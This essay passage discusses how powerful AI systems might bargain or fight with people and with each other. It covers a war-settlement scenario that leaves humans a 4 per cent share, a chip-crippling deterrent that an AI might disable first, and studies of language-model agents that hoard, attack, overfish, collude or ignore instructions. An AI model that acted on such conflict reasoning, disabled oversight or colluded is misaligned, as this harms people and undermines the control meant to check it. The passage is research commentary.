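*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) considers what two AI systems might do with this ability. Each commits to a program that sets its demands and its response if bargaining fails. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Two systems using this program could split the resource equally, since neither would accept less than half. But a system using it would fight one that had already committed to demanding 70 per cent.

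Systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Each system has a reason to commit before its rival does. It may also refuse to learn what its rival has committed to, because there is little point in threatening a system that won't hear the threat. If both do this, they may discover too late that their demands clash. DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems will reach a stable outcome, and leaves out private information and reputation.

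The model covers AI systems bargaining with each other. A deal with people would be harder, because people would need tools that could prove what a complicated system will do, and the AI would have to trust governments that can repeal their own laws. A small deal could work if a neutral third party held money or computing time until both sides had done their part, but neither side could easily hand over enough to guarantee peace.

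### A settlement that leaves people with little

A powerful AI might negotiate because war would waste resources, as some supporters of faster AI development expect, but people might not like the terms. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war over 100 units, and the war would cost it 3. It expects to gain 96 from fighting, so people can get at most 4 in a settlement.

Whether people could live on a 4 per cent share would depend on what that share included. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would need about 6 million square kilometres, or roughly 4 per cent of the world's land. They might all survive, but most would be far more crowded than they are now. If the AI kept growing stronger, it might demand new terms.

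People could demand more if war would do more damage to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. If this raised the damage to the AI from 3 to 30, people could demand up to 31. But the AI would have a strong reason to disable the system first, and an accident could destroy an industry that people also use.

### Wolves among monkeys

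Some writers are more hopeful because rivals in nature often help, avoid or ignore each other. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25 per cent away from them. A wolf that attacked a young monkey would risk losing this advantage.

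Such cases show that a stronger animal can do better by leaving a weaker one alone, but we can learn much less from them about how often peace would follow if an AI wanted what people need. Most pairs of species hardly compete, so they have little reason to destroy each other. Any count of living species also leaves out those that competitors have already wiped out. The wolves still need the monkeys' help to catch more rodents, whereas an AI might find a better way to get whatever people had been providing.

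### AI agents that share a limited resource

Researchers can watch AI agents compete on a small scale. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained two simple agents to collect apples in a game called Gathering. The apples grew back after a while, and each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no points. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

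In a later study, GovSim (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested language-model agents that could talk to each other. Five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit, so each agent could safely take 10 tonnes a month. Most of the 15 models tested overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best kept it going for a year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Overfishing was about a fifth worse when the agents couldn't talk.

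More capable models don't always share better. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave agents 100 points each, which they could keep or put into a pool that doubled and was then split equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while the company's o1 model, which works through a problem before answering, contributed 20 per cent of the time. An agent earned more by keeping its points whatever the others did, so o1 may have contributed less because it was better at working out the payoffs. But Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated GovSim that year with groups that mixed stronger and weaker models, and found that the stronger ones could lead the weaker ones to fish sustainably.

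In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language-model agents on a grid where they died if they ran out of energy. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. They often shared when food was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked more than 80 per cent of the time. In a separate test, all the agents obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure when the path was safe, but only 33 per cent obeyed when they had to cross a deadly zone.

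In 2025, Zhihong Chen and colleagues simulated something closer to a conflict between people and AI, in which two human characters and a robot run by a language model all needed food. DeepSeek's models often hoarded the food, while OpenAI's showed more restraint. Different instructions could make even the restrained models behave badly, so these results may reflect the instructions as much as any lasting goal.

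Agents can also waste a resource without attacking anyone. In early 2026 Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson had agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a system with a fixed capacity. If too many asked at once, the system overloaded. The agents often did worse than if they had flipped coins, and more capable models caused more overloads. The agents fell into three groups, with 48 per cent acting opportunistically, 27 per cent aggressively and 25 per cent cautiously.

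Enforced rules can improve such results. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 study by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, had language-model agents run competing firms that could raise their profits by jointly limiting supply. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs. Telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference, but monitoring them and penalising collusion cut the figure to 5.6 per cent. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that AI systems with something to lose would respond to penalties. But these agents could not attack the institution that punished them.
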